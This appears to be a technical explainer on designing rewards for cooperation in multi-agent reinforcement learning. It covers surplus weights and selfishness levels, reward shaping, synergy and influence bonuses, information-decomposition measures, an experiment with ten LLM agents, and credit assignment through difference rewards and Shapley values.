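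Expressing each agent's reward as a fraction of its own range of outcomes helps when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. A reward that penalises unequal results can push the prisoner with the longer sentence to defect to narrow the gap. Measured within their own ranges, both prisoners score 0.67. In asymmetric versions of longer social dilemmas, agents that compared rewards in this way learned to cooperate sooner than agents that compared raw rewards.

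However, putting gains on a common scale does not by itself reward cooperation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains language models to negotiate, and in its price negotiations it rewards each side for the share of the bargaining range it captures. Each side can increase its share only by reducing the other's, so this reward trains the models to bargain hard over a fixed surplus.

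### How much weight the total needs

When agents keep their own rewards, the designer must also choose β, the weight on the surplus. Constants drop out, so it is enough to add β times the total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's reward becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 6β | 5β |
| **Defect** | 5 + 5β | 1 + 2β |

The threshold of 2 given earlier applies when the other agent cooperates, but if the other agent defects, cooperating is the better reply once β exceeds 1/3. Between these values, the stable outcome is for one agent to cooperate while the other exploits it. In the original payoffs, the cooperator then gets 0 and the defector gets 5. The logged surplus rises by 3, because the total has gone from 2 to 5, but the cooperator is worse off than under mutual defection. A designer who raises β gradually will pass through this range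 and should track each agent's own payoff while doing so.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give a general method for finding the threshold. They call this smallest sufficient weight the game's selfishness level. For every change from the best joint outcome by which one agent could gain, they divide that agent's gain by the group's loss. The largest ratio is the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 and the pair loses 6 − 5 = 1, so the ratio is 2.

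The selfishness level can grow with the size of the group. In a public goods game, n players pay into a pot that is multiplied by m and split equally among them, and the selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 2, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for a hundred. In some games no weight is enough. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level for the tragedy of the commons, where users of a shared resource choose how much to take. At the best joint outcome, taking slightly more gives the taker a real gain but barely reduces the group's total payoff, so the ratio of individual gain to group loss has no upper limit. A large weight should still bring the agents close to the best outcome.

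Agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when a game's selfishness level is 0. The stag hunt has a level of 0 because both hunters choosing stag is already an equilibrium, yet learners tend to settle on hare. Adding a weight β on the total reward can still help. Against a partner who picks at random, stag earns 2 + 5.5β on average and hare earns 3 + 4.5β, so stag is the better choice once β exceeds 1.

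Published weights are hard to compare because researchers write the formula in different ways. Adding the total payoff to an agent's own payoff with a weight of 2 is equivalent to giving the agent 60% of its own payoff and 40% of its partner's. The weights should also be similar across agents. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) simulated prisoner's dilemmas between agents that gave different weights to each other's welfare. When one agent gave its partner's welfare a weight of 0.6 and the partner gave the agent's welfare no weight, the agent cooperated, the partner defected, and their payoffs differed by 5 points per round. A developer who adds a surplus term only to its own agents may be training them to be exploited.

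### Measuring the weight in longer games

Few environments have a payoff table from which to calculate the threshold. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others:

R′ᵢ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the other agents' rewards.

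With s = 1, agents are fully selfish, and with s = 1/n each receives an equal share of the total, which is a team reward. The self-interest level is the largest s at which agents still cooperate fully. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.6.

To start from selfish behaviour, the researchers trained one agent alone, added others one at a time, and then lowered s in steps. They trained for 9,000 episodes at each step, with five random seeds. Their estimate is the largest s whose total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s. Two of the environments, each with seven agents, were Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick a patch bare, and Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The table adds the equivalent value of β.

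| Share kept, s | Equivalent β | Total in Commons Harvest | Total in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.67 | **540** | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 510 | **4,613** |
| 0.22 | 1.5 | 524 | 4,289 |

Agents in Commons Harvest needed a β between 0.5 and 0.67, and those in Clean Up needed one between 0.67 and 1. The change in Commons Harvest was abrupt, with the total almost doubling from one step to the next. In further runs starting from agents trained alone, the estimated level outperformed a full team reward in both environments. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn what its own actions achieved more easily when it keeps more of its own reward. In those runs, agents also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly, so the threshold depends partly on where training starts.

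A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because the mushrooms that benefit everyone also gave a selfish agent more reward in the long run. Eating them made more of the same kind grow. Agents learned to eat them only when the researchers added partners gradually. When those agents shared rewards, their total reward fell slightly, probably because sharing made the best selfish strategy harder to learn. A designer whose agents fail to cooperate should check whether the agents' interests conflict before raising β.

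Even at the right weight, the gains can be very unequal. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Reward sharing gave it part of the reward for the others' apples, but if that sharing exists only during training, the cleaner's actual payoff is zero.

### Balancing gains during training

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, try to prevent this with FCGrad, a method that changes the training update but not the rewards. Each agent estimates its own return and the group's average return, then computes a gradient for each, which is the direction to adjust its policy to increase that return. If the gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they do, it follows the gradient for whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that conflicts with the other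 gradient.

Suppose an agent's own gradient is (2, 0) and the group's is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, and a negative value means they conflict. If the agent is earning less than average, it moves in the direction

(2, 0) − (−2/2) × (−1, 1) = (1, 1).

This direction has an inner product of 2 with the gradient of the agent's own return and 0 with the gradient of the group's return, so a small step along it raises the agent's return and leaves the group's roughly unchanged. An agent that earns more than average does the reverse.

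Kim and Sycara prove that neither return falls if the steps are small enough, and that the gap between the returns shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice. Their proof also covers only one agent's update, while all the agents change at once during training. In addition, an inner product of zero rules out a fall in return only to first order.

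They tested the method in three environments that favour some agents. In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are the green agent's colour, and when an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. In Cleanup and Harvest, which resemble the environments that Willis and colleagues used, two of the four agents start nearer the apples. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents earn the same.

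| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 0.122 | 0.536 | **0.087** |
| Fixed mix of both gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | **0.010** | **0.223** | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of agents trained on the group return alone, and the worst-off agent did better than under any other method. The penalty for unequal rewards gave slightly more equal results in Harvest, but its returns there were poor. Most of the improvement in Cleanup came from mixing the two gradients, which cut the coefficient from 0.558 to 0.266. Handling conflicts between them reduced it by a further 0.043, a small difference for an experiment with four random seeds. FCGrad still needs a weight for the mix, and the researchers used a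 different one in each environment.

FCGrad pushes agents towards equal returns, which can leave them with unequal gains over their baselines. If two agents have baselines of 4 and 2 and each gets a return of 6, their gains are 2 and 4. A designer interested in surplus could compare each agent's gain with the average gain, though Kim and Sycara did not test this.

### Shaping rewards and when to remove them

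Sometimes the designer is happy with the original goal and only wants the agents to reach it faster. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to do this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the environment moves from s to s′. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves only the potentials of the first and last states. If the last one is zero, the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start.

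Suppose two robot arms must lift a bar, and the potential Φ is the number of arms gripping it. With γ = 0.9, gripping adds 0.9 to the reward and letting go on the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so an arm that keeps gripping and releasing gains nothing. With a fixed bonus of 1 for every grip, it could collect reward indefinitely without lifting the bar. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains why the potential must be set to zero when an episode ends. Otherwise, arms that hold the bar until time runs out would keep part of the bonus.

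The guarantee extends to several agents, each with its own potential. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, and that any other form of shaping would change the equilibria of some game. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that it can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn, so it might help in a stag hunt.

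Most bonuses for synergy lack this guarantee. Agents usually receive them each time an event occurs, such as a joint effect or a message, and keep them even if they undo the result. Many bonuses also rely on a model that changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while estimates of value and novelty keep changing.

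Researchers have found ways to restore the guarantee. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses changing estimates of each agent's contribution as a potential that depends on time as well as state. The terms still cancel if the designer subtracts the potential's value from the earlier step instead of recomputing it with the updated model. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that lets the agent collect a bonus during the episode, then subtracts the accumulated amount at the end. It works for any bonus that does not depend on later actions. With discounting, the deduction has to be larger than the bonus. At γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 20 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 8.2, so long episodes can end with very large penalties.

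A simpler solution is to fade the bonus out. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents in the cooking game Overcooked receive extra reward for actions such as picking up ingredients. The weight on this reward falls steadily to zero over 60 million steps, so by the end the agents are rewarded only for delivering dishes. That schedule covers all of training, which leaves the agents no time to practise on the true reward alone. Reaching zero earlier and continuing to train is probably safer, because the agents then have time to lose habits that only earned the bonus.

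How fast the bonus should fade depends on how well it guides learning. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) tested this with single simulated robots that received a bonus for resembling an expert. A slow fade worked better when the expert was nearly as good as an ordinary trained agent, and a fast fade worked better when the expert was much worse. By the same logic, a bonus based on a crude measure of synergy should fade quickly.

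Fading out the bonus is the wrong choice when cooperation is worthwhile only because of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with β = 3 learn to cooperate. Once β falls below 2, each agent again earns more by defecting against a cooperator, and further training will tend to undo their cooperation. The designer must then keep the bonus as long as the agents keep learning, or change their actual payoffs so that cooperation is worthwhile without it.

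## Measuring and rewarding synergy without payoffs: joint effects and information

Every formula so far needs payoffs, which sparse-reward tasks rarely provide early in training. A designer can instead measure synergy in something that varies from the start, such as how an object moves or how the agents' actions depend on one another. But a bonus based on such a measure can be high even when the agents achieve nothing useful.

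### Effects that need two agents

The explicit synergy bonus goes back to Chitnis and colleagues, who calculate it from models of each agent acting alone. Let s be the state of the environment, such as the position of a bar, and let a_A and a_B be the agents' actions. The model f_A predicts the state after A acts by itself, and f_B does the same for B. (Both models also use the agent's own posture, which the formulas here leave out.) Chaining the two gives the result to expect if A acted first and B second:

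f_chain = f_B(f_A(s, a_A), a_B).

The bonus is the distance between this prediction and the state s′ that actually follows:

r₁ = ‖s′ − f_chain‖.

Suppose the chained models predict that a heavy bar will rise 2 cm, because neither arm has ever lifted it alone. If the arms lift together and the bar rises 10 cm, the bonus is 8. If one arm nudges the bar while the other does nothing, the prediction is about right, so the bonus is close to zero.

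A second version replaces the actual outcome with the prediction of a joint model, f_joint, which learns from both agents' actions during training:

r₂ = ‖f_joint − f_chain‖.

f_joint only approximates the real outcome, so r₂ measures synergy less accurately than r₁. But both terms of r₂ come from neural networks, which are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the bonus and adjust the policy accordingly. It can't do this with r₁, because the real outcome comes from a simulator it can't differentiate.

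Chitnis and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks. In four of them, two robot arms had to open a bottle, pick up a slippery ball, turn a corkscrew or lift a heavy bar. In the fifth, two ant-like robots had to push a block to a target, and in the sixth, two football players each had to possess the ball before scoring. The agents chose from a library of hand-designed skills, which made exploration easier. The researchers trained each single-agent model on 100,000 samples of random solo play and then froze it. The agents' reward was the bonus plus ten times the task reward.

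There were four methods for comparison:

- **Random policy:** each agent picks skills at random.
- **Separate surprise:** each agent follows a policy that it learned alone, by seeking outcomes that its own model failed to predict.
- **Task reward only:** the agents train without a bonus.
- **Joint surprise:** the agents receive the task reward and a bonus for outcomes that the joint model failed to predict.

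Averaged over five random seeds, the synergy bonus beat all four, and in some cases agents solved the task consistently with up to five times fewer samples. Joint surprise performed worse than the task reward alone because the agents learned to exploit errors in the joint model. With ordinary policy-gradient training, r₁ beat r₂, as expected since r₁ is more accurate, but r₂ did best when training used its differentiability.

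The method extends to three agents by chaining three models, but the order of the chain then matters more. Averaging over all six orders made little difference in three-agent versions of block pushing and football, where the bonus again sped up learning. Ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so a designer would have to sample a few.

When trained without the task reward, the agents still learned to act synergistically, but they didn't solve the tasks. Chitnis and colleagues describe this result from videos and give no success rates, but it follows from the formula, because the bonus measures how far the actual outcome is from the chained prediction, regardless of whether the difference helps with the task. Suppose A alone would push a block 10 cm towards a goal, and B alone would grip the block without moving it. The chained prediction is a move of 10 cm. If B grips the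 block while A pushes, and the block stays put, the pair earns a bonus of 10 even though B has kept A from moving the block towards the goal.

As with a frozen baseline, the agents cannot raise the bonus by performing badly alone, but the single-agent models can go out of date. If A discovers a skilful solo move that never occurred in random play, A's single-agent model will predict the outcome badly and A will earn a synergy bonus for working alone. The bonus can also miss cooperation, because it is calculated one step at a time. If A hands B a tool and B uses it a minute later, the single-agent models may predict each step correctly. Chitnis and colleagues suggest extending the method to sequences of actions.

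A recent successor needs no model of the environment. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, study tasks that pay nothing unless a minimum number of agents coordinate. If each agent receives a bonus for its own new observations, the agents tend to explore the same places. The researchers instead score how well agent i's current observation oᵢ fits its teammates' observations o₋ᵢ. They compare this with the fit of õᵢ, its observation one step earlier, which stands in for staying inactive:

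score = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ).

They estimate these likelihoods by counting similar observations earlier in the episode. With 10 similar cases for the actual observation and 2 for the inactive one, the score is 1.43. The published algorithm then reverses the sign and applies a function that keeps the result positive, which gives a bonus of 0.21. Swapping the two counts would give a bonus of 1.64. As written, the algorithm gives larger bonuses for unusual observations, although the paper's stated aim is to reward observations consistent with the team's behaviour. A designer who reuses the method should decide which kind of observation to reward.

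In the experiments, the agents learned faster with this bonus than with one for individual exploration, and did best with both. *MIR* (2025) similarly adds bonuses for individual and mutual exploration to the task reward.

### Influence over other agents

Agents can also earn a bonus for changing what their partners do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare agent j's behaviour after agent k's actual action with its average behaviour over all the actions k might have taken. Agent k's bonus is

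cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose j turns left 90% of the time when k moves and 10% of the time when k waits, and k does each half the time. On average j turns left 50% of the time, so k earns 0.53 bits whichever it does. If j ignores k, the bonus is zero. Averaged over many steps, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

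Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in the apple-picking dilemmas Cleanup and Harvest. Groups with the bonus eventually earned significantly more in total than groups of ordinary agents, and more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but received no bonus. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was heading for an apple, so a partner that couldn't see the apple could infer from the movement that one had grown.

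In a second experiment, the agents could send messages, and senders earned the bonus when a message changed what the receivers did. Receivers chose their actions to maximise their own reward, so they had no reason to follow messages that did not help them. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on the influence bonus alone.

This safeguard protects the receiver better than it protects the group. A message that leads a partner to strip a shared patch of apples can help that partner and harm everyone else. Influence through physical actions lacks even this safeguard, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) bases its bonus on whether an agent's action can affect another agent's next state in the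 current situation. Its example of strong influence is a robot close to another and in line with the other's direction of travel, but a robot in that position may be about to help or may just be in the way.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes an alternative in which an altruistic agent acts to increase another agent's empowerment, meaning that agent's capacity to affect its own future. Blocking a corridor would lower the other agent's empowerment, so this measure distinguishes help from obstruction. But more options do not always lead to a higher payoff.

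The clearest evidence against rewarding dependence for its own sake comes from a small rescue game in *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Two agents choose which of three animals to rescue, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Other goes to A | Other goes to B | Other goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes to A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Goes to B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Goes to C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

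The two agents do best when both rescue A, but an agent whose partner picks at random loses 6.3 on average by going to A and gains 3.7 by going to C. Two existing methods that maximise mutual information were more likely than PMIC, the researchers' own method, to settle on a worse target. By the measures those two methods use, pairs that rescued B or C could be at least as closely correlated as pairs that rescued A.

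The mutual information between two agents' actions can even fall as their reward rises. If the agents go to B together half the time and to C together the other half, they have 1 bit of mutual information and an average reward of 6. If they always go to A together, their reward rises to 11, but their mutual information falls to 0 bits because neither agent's action varies.

PMIC uses returns to determine which dependence between states and joint actions to encourage. It keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode enters the good store if its return beats both the recent average and the worst return already there, and otherwise it enters the bad store. Training then increases the mutual information between states and joint actions in the good store and reduces it in the bad one. Li and colleagues report better results than other methods on a wide range of benchmarks. However, the method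 needs returns to differ between episodes. If every episode scores zero, they all go into the bad store, so PMIC offers little help on the sparse-reward tasks where a synergy bonus is attractive.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information does not distinguish agents that copy each other from agents that complement each other. Partial information decomposition tries to do so. It takes two or more sources, such as agents' actions, and a target Y, such as the group's result. With two sources, it divides the information they jointly carry about the target into four parts:

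I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The table gives examples in which each source is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1.

| Case | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X₁, and X₂ is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
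| Y copies X₁, and X₂ always equals X₁ | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, which are independent | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, so it is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only X₁ leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true of X₂. Knowing both inputs determines Y, so together they provide one bit of information about Y, even though neither provides any alone.

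Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers need information decomposition because they use "synergy" to mean different things. In work on teams, it may mean outperforming independent agents, while in work on the inside of a language model, it may mean an interaction between components. Riedl and Rosas propose a common test: a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Researchers can then use data to check and dispute claims of synergy. Riedl and Rosas want to clarify what each simpler measure captures, not replace those measures.

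They also point out a trade-off between redundancy, which makes a group robust, and synergy, which makes it fragile. A group that loses one source keeps all its information in the table's second case, but loses all of it in the exclusive-or case. A reward for synergy alone could therefore push a team towards arrangements in which the failure of any one agent ruins the result.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

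Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests whether synergy is associated with success. Ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1 each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many agents are in the group or what the others guessed. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reason alike and guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so to hit a target such as 203, some must guess higher than others.

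Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups. The first contained only the game's instructions and the advice to search by halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third combined personas with an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

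For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how much information about their next guesses was available only from their two current guesses together. The group's score was the median over all pairs. Tested group by group, this pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of groups with plain instructions, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others, which was meant to encourage coordination. But that instruction was the only one under which sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error, which Riedl interprets as a sign of stable coordination.

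The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did alone. Synergy was more strongly associated with success in groups that also had more redundancy. Riedl explains that a successful group needs agents that pursue the same goal but play different roles. This fits the game well, since the agents must all respond to the feedback, but not all in the same way.

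The result is only suggestive. A game ends when the group succeeds, so failing groups have more time to develop complex patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy over the first ten rounds only, and reweighted the data because about 23% of groups had finished before then. Riedl randomised the prompts but not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so other differences between groups could explain the interaction. A test of whether the third prompt improved performance by raising synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The study covers only one game. It also has no single-agent comparison, so it can't show whether the groups created a surplus in the sense of the equal-budget ladder.

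Tests with weaker agents show that a group can have synergy and still fail. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, succeeded in only 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the prompt. Most groups got stuck alternating between totals that were too high and too low. The pairwise test, pooled over all these groups, still showed highly significant synergy.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

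Partial information decomposition has no single agreed formula. With two sources, a researcher can measure three quantities, which are the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both. The decomposition has four unknown parts, so the researcher must add a definition of one of them. The equations then give

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red.

Suppose Y is 1 only if two independent coin flips both come up 1. Each input alone provides 0.311 bits about Y, and both together provide 0.811. The amount of synergy depends on the definition:

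| Definition | Synergy in bits |
|---|---|
| Joint information minus the sum of the separate amounts | 0.189 |
| Most that one can disclose about Y without revealing anything about either input | 0.311 |
| Redundancy set to the smaller of the two separate amounts | 0.500 |

According to Riedl and Rosas, no such definition can have every property researchers want, so none is best for every purpose. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures and their properties. A designer should choose one measure before training and check the results with another.

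The formula also shows that overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Redundancy cannot exceed what either source provides, so setting it to the smaller of the two separate amounts gives the highest possible estimate of synergy. Riedl's regression uses this rule, which Riedl treats as a cautious choice for estimating synergy.

The number of parts in a full decomposition grows extremely fast with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Researchers with larger groups therefore measure only pairs or triples, or use a summary measure.

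Measuring only pairs of agents misses any synergy that needs three or more, such as the part of the parcel sorters' surplus that appeared only when all three worked together. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) fitted models with only pairwise interactions to data with more complex structure. The models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1% but underestimated synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables.

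The most common summary is O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For n variables with joint entropy H(X), where entropy measures uncertainty in bits, it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ means all the variables except Xⱼ. Two independent coin flips and their exclusive-or have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Three copies of one coin flip give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. If a group contains one trio of each kind, unrelated to each other, its O-information is 0, although it has plenty of both synergy and redundancy. Riedl's finding about their interaction would be invisible in this number.

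Some tests also require a group variable V, such as the total error in the guessing game. One of Riedl's tests calculates how well V predicts its own next value, then subtracts how well each agent's action predicts it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

If ten agents act identically and each fully predicts a one-bit V, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. A negative score therefore does not rule out synergy. The theory doesn't determine which V to use or how far ahead to predict. These choices matter even more in a reward than in an analysis, because the agents will learn whatever makes the chosen V predictable. For example, if V is the group's error, they could learn to make it swing regularly between too high and too low.

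Small technical choices can reverse a conclusion. Riedl repeated the pairwise test with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two. After removing linear time trends, he found significant synergy under the plain and persona prompts but not under the prompt to think about others (p = 0.991). When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback without coordinating, he found significant synergy only under the prompt to think about others (p = 0.025). Rewards based on these two versions of the test would have favoured different groups.

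### Synergy without value

All of these measures detect dependence, which is very common and may be useful, pointless or harmful, so a high score is weak evidence that a group has achieved anything. Liardi and colleagues generated systems at random and found that synergy usually outweighs redundancy, more strongly as systems grow. Synergy dominates in about 63% of the possible correlation patterns among three normally distributed variables. With eight variables, they needed more than a thousand random draws to find one system where it did not. They do not know whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones, because evolution and engineering may favour redundancy.

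They also prove that if several variables are independent and another is any function of them, the whole system is never dominated by redundancy. This applies to agents that ignore each other and a result that depends on all of them, so any synergy there comes from the rules of the task. Synergy may also come from the surroundings, since *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) shows that changing how strongly a system's parts are coupled to a shared environment can turn redundancy into synergy.

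Measuring synergy with respect to the payoff does not solve the problem. Suppose two agents each press one of two buttons, and the team receives 1 if they press the same button and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour | Average payoff | Synergistic information about the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each presses a button at random | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Both always press the left button | 1 | 0 |
| They always press different buttons | 0 | 0 |

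When the agents press at random, neither action alone predicts the payoff, but both together determine it, as with exclusive-or. The payoff stops varying once the team always succeeds, so the actions then carry no information about it. An agent trained to maximise synergistic information about success would therefore learn to keep the outcome uncertain.

The correct answer to each question is a better target, because it varies from one question to the next even if the team is always right. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMAS*, use it to train a system that builds workflows for language models, deciding which steps to include and how to connect them. When several messages feed into one step, the system earns a bonus of

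max(0, I − Σₖ Unₖ − Red),

where I is how closely the combined messages match the correct answer, and the other terms are the parts of that match that individual messages or their overlap can explain. Strictly, this is a measure of similarity modelled on information decomposition. That has one advantage, because true mutual information ignores whether an answer is right. On yes-or-no questions, a team that always gives the wrong answer carries complete information about the right one.

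With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system scored 73.6 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts. It scored 69.3 without the module containing this bonus, and 70.6 with O-information in place of the module. The module also rewards messages for contributing evenly, so the synergy term may not account for the whole gain. Training requires known answers, which a designer could use to reward correct answers directly, so the synergy bonus is useful mainly for giving feedback on unfinished workflows.

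When the task gives no such feedback, a bonus for joint effects can help agents find their first successes, and the designer can phase it out once success becomes common. Information measures are probably more useful for monitoring a group than for training it, because agents have no incentive to raise a score that doesn't affect their reward. If synergy rises during training but the task result doesn't change, the designer can examine sample episodes to see what the agents are doing together.

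## Paying each agent for its contribution

When a team earns a reward, the designer must decide how much of it to credit to each agent. Giving every agent the full reward encourages behaviour that helps the team, but learning can be slow in large teams. Rewarding each agent only for its own success gives a clearer signal, but can teach agents to succeed at the team's expense.

### Team rewards and own success

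Under a team reward, an agent that does nothing still receives whatever its teammates earn. If sorter C idles during a run in which A and B happen to do well, training makes C more likely to idle. These errors cancel out over many runs, since the team sorts 15 parcels when C works and 10 when it idles. But that difference of 5 has to be detected amid the variation that A and B cause.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a team reward moves each agent's policy in the right direction on average, but is noisy. They measured this noise in teams of language models answering maths questions. Before training, an estimate of one agent's own contribution was 41% as noisy as the team reward in a team of three, 15% in a team of six and 9% in a team of nine.

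Rewarding each agent for its own success has a different fault. Suppose two agents each write an answer, and a router program sends agent 1's answer to the user 80% of the time and agent 2's the other 20%. Only the agent whose answer is sent gets the reward. If both answers are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8 on average, although the user would get a correct answer without it. If only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the team's expected reward by 0.8 but loses nothing itself. Agents trained this way learn to get their answers chosen, even when a teammate's answer is better. In eight small systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the training direction exactly, training with this rule always ended with a worse team result than training with the team reward.

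### Difference rewards, dividends and the Shapley value

A difference reward pays agent i the group's result minus the result without it:

Dᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

Sorters A, B and C produce 15 together. B and C alone produce 2, A and C produce 6, and A and B produce 10. The difference rewards are therefore 13 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. An agent can't affect what the others would do without it, so the difference reward encourages the same behaviour as the team reward, usually with less noise.

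These rewards add up to 27, although the team sorts only 15 parcels. Harsanyi dividends show where the extra 12 comes from. A group's dividend is the part of its value that no smaller group within it explains:

Δ(S) = v(S) − Σ Δ(T), summed over every smaller group T inside S.

A and B sort 10 parcels together and 4 and 2 alone, so the pair's dividend is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. The full team's dividend is 15 minus the dividends of all the single agents and pairs, which leaves 3. The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members:

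φᵢ = Σ Δ(S)/|S|, summed over every group S that contains i.

| Group | Dividend | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | | |
| B | 2 | | 2 | |
| C | 0 | | | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | **5** | **2** |

Difference rewards instead give each member of a group the group's whole dividend. They count the pairs' 6 parcels twice and the trio's 3 parcels three times, so they add up to 12 more than the true total.

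You can also calculate the Shapley value by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the total. A adds 4 if it comes first, 8 if it comes second, after B, 6 if it comes second, after C, and 13 if it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 8.

The excess of 27 over 15 does no harm in training, because the rewards are only used to compute updates and nobody has to fund them. It matters when agents or their owners keep what they receive, as with side payments, because someone must then supply the extra 12. It also matters if the designer sums the credits to report what the team produced.

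Credits that add up to the total can weaken the incentive to work. Suppose C's work uses energy, which carries a penalty of 3 for C. The team gains 5 from that work, so C should do it. A difference reward of 5 leaves C with 2 after the penalty, but a Shapley value of 2 leaves it with −1, which teaches it to idle.

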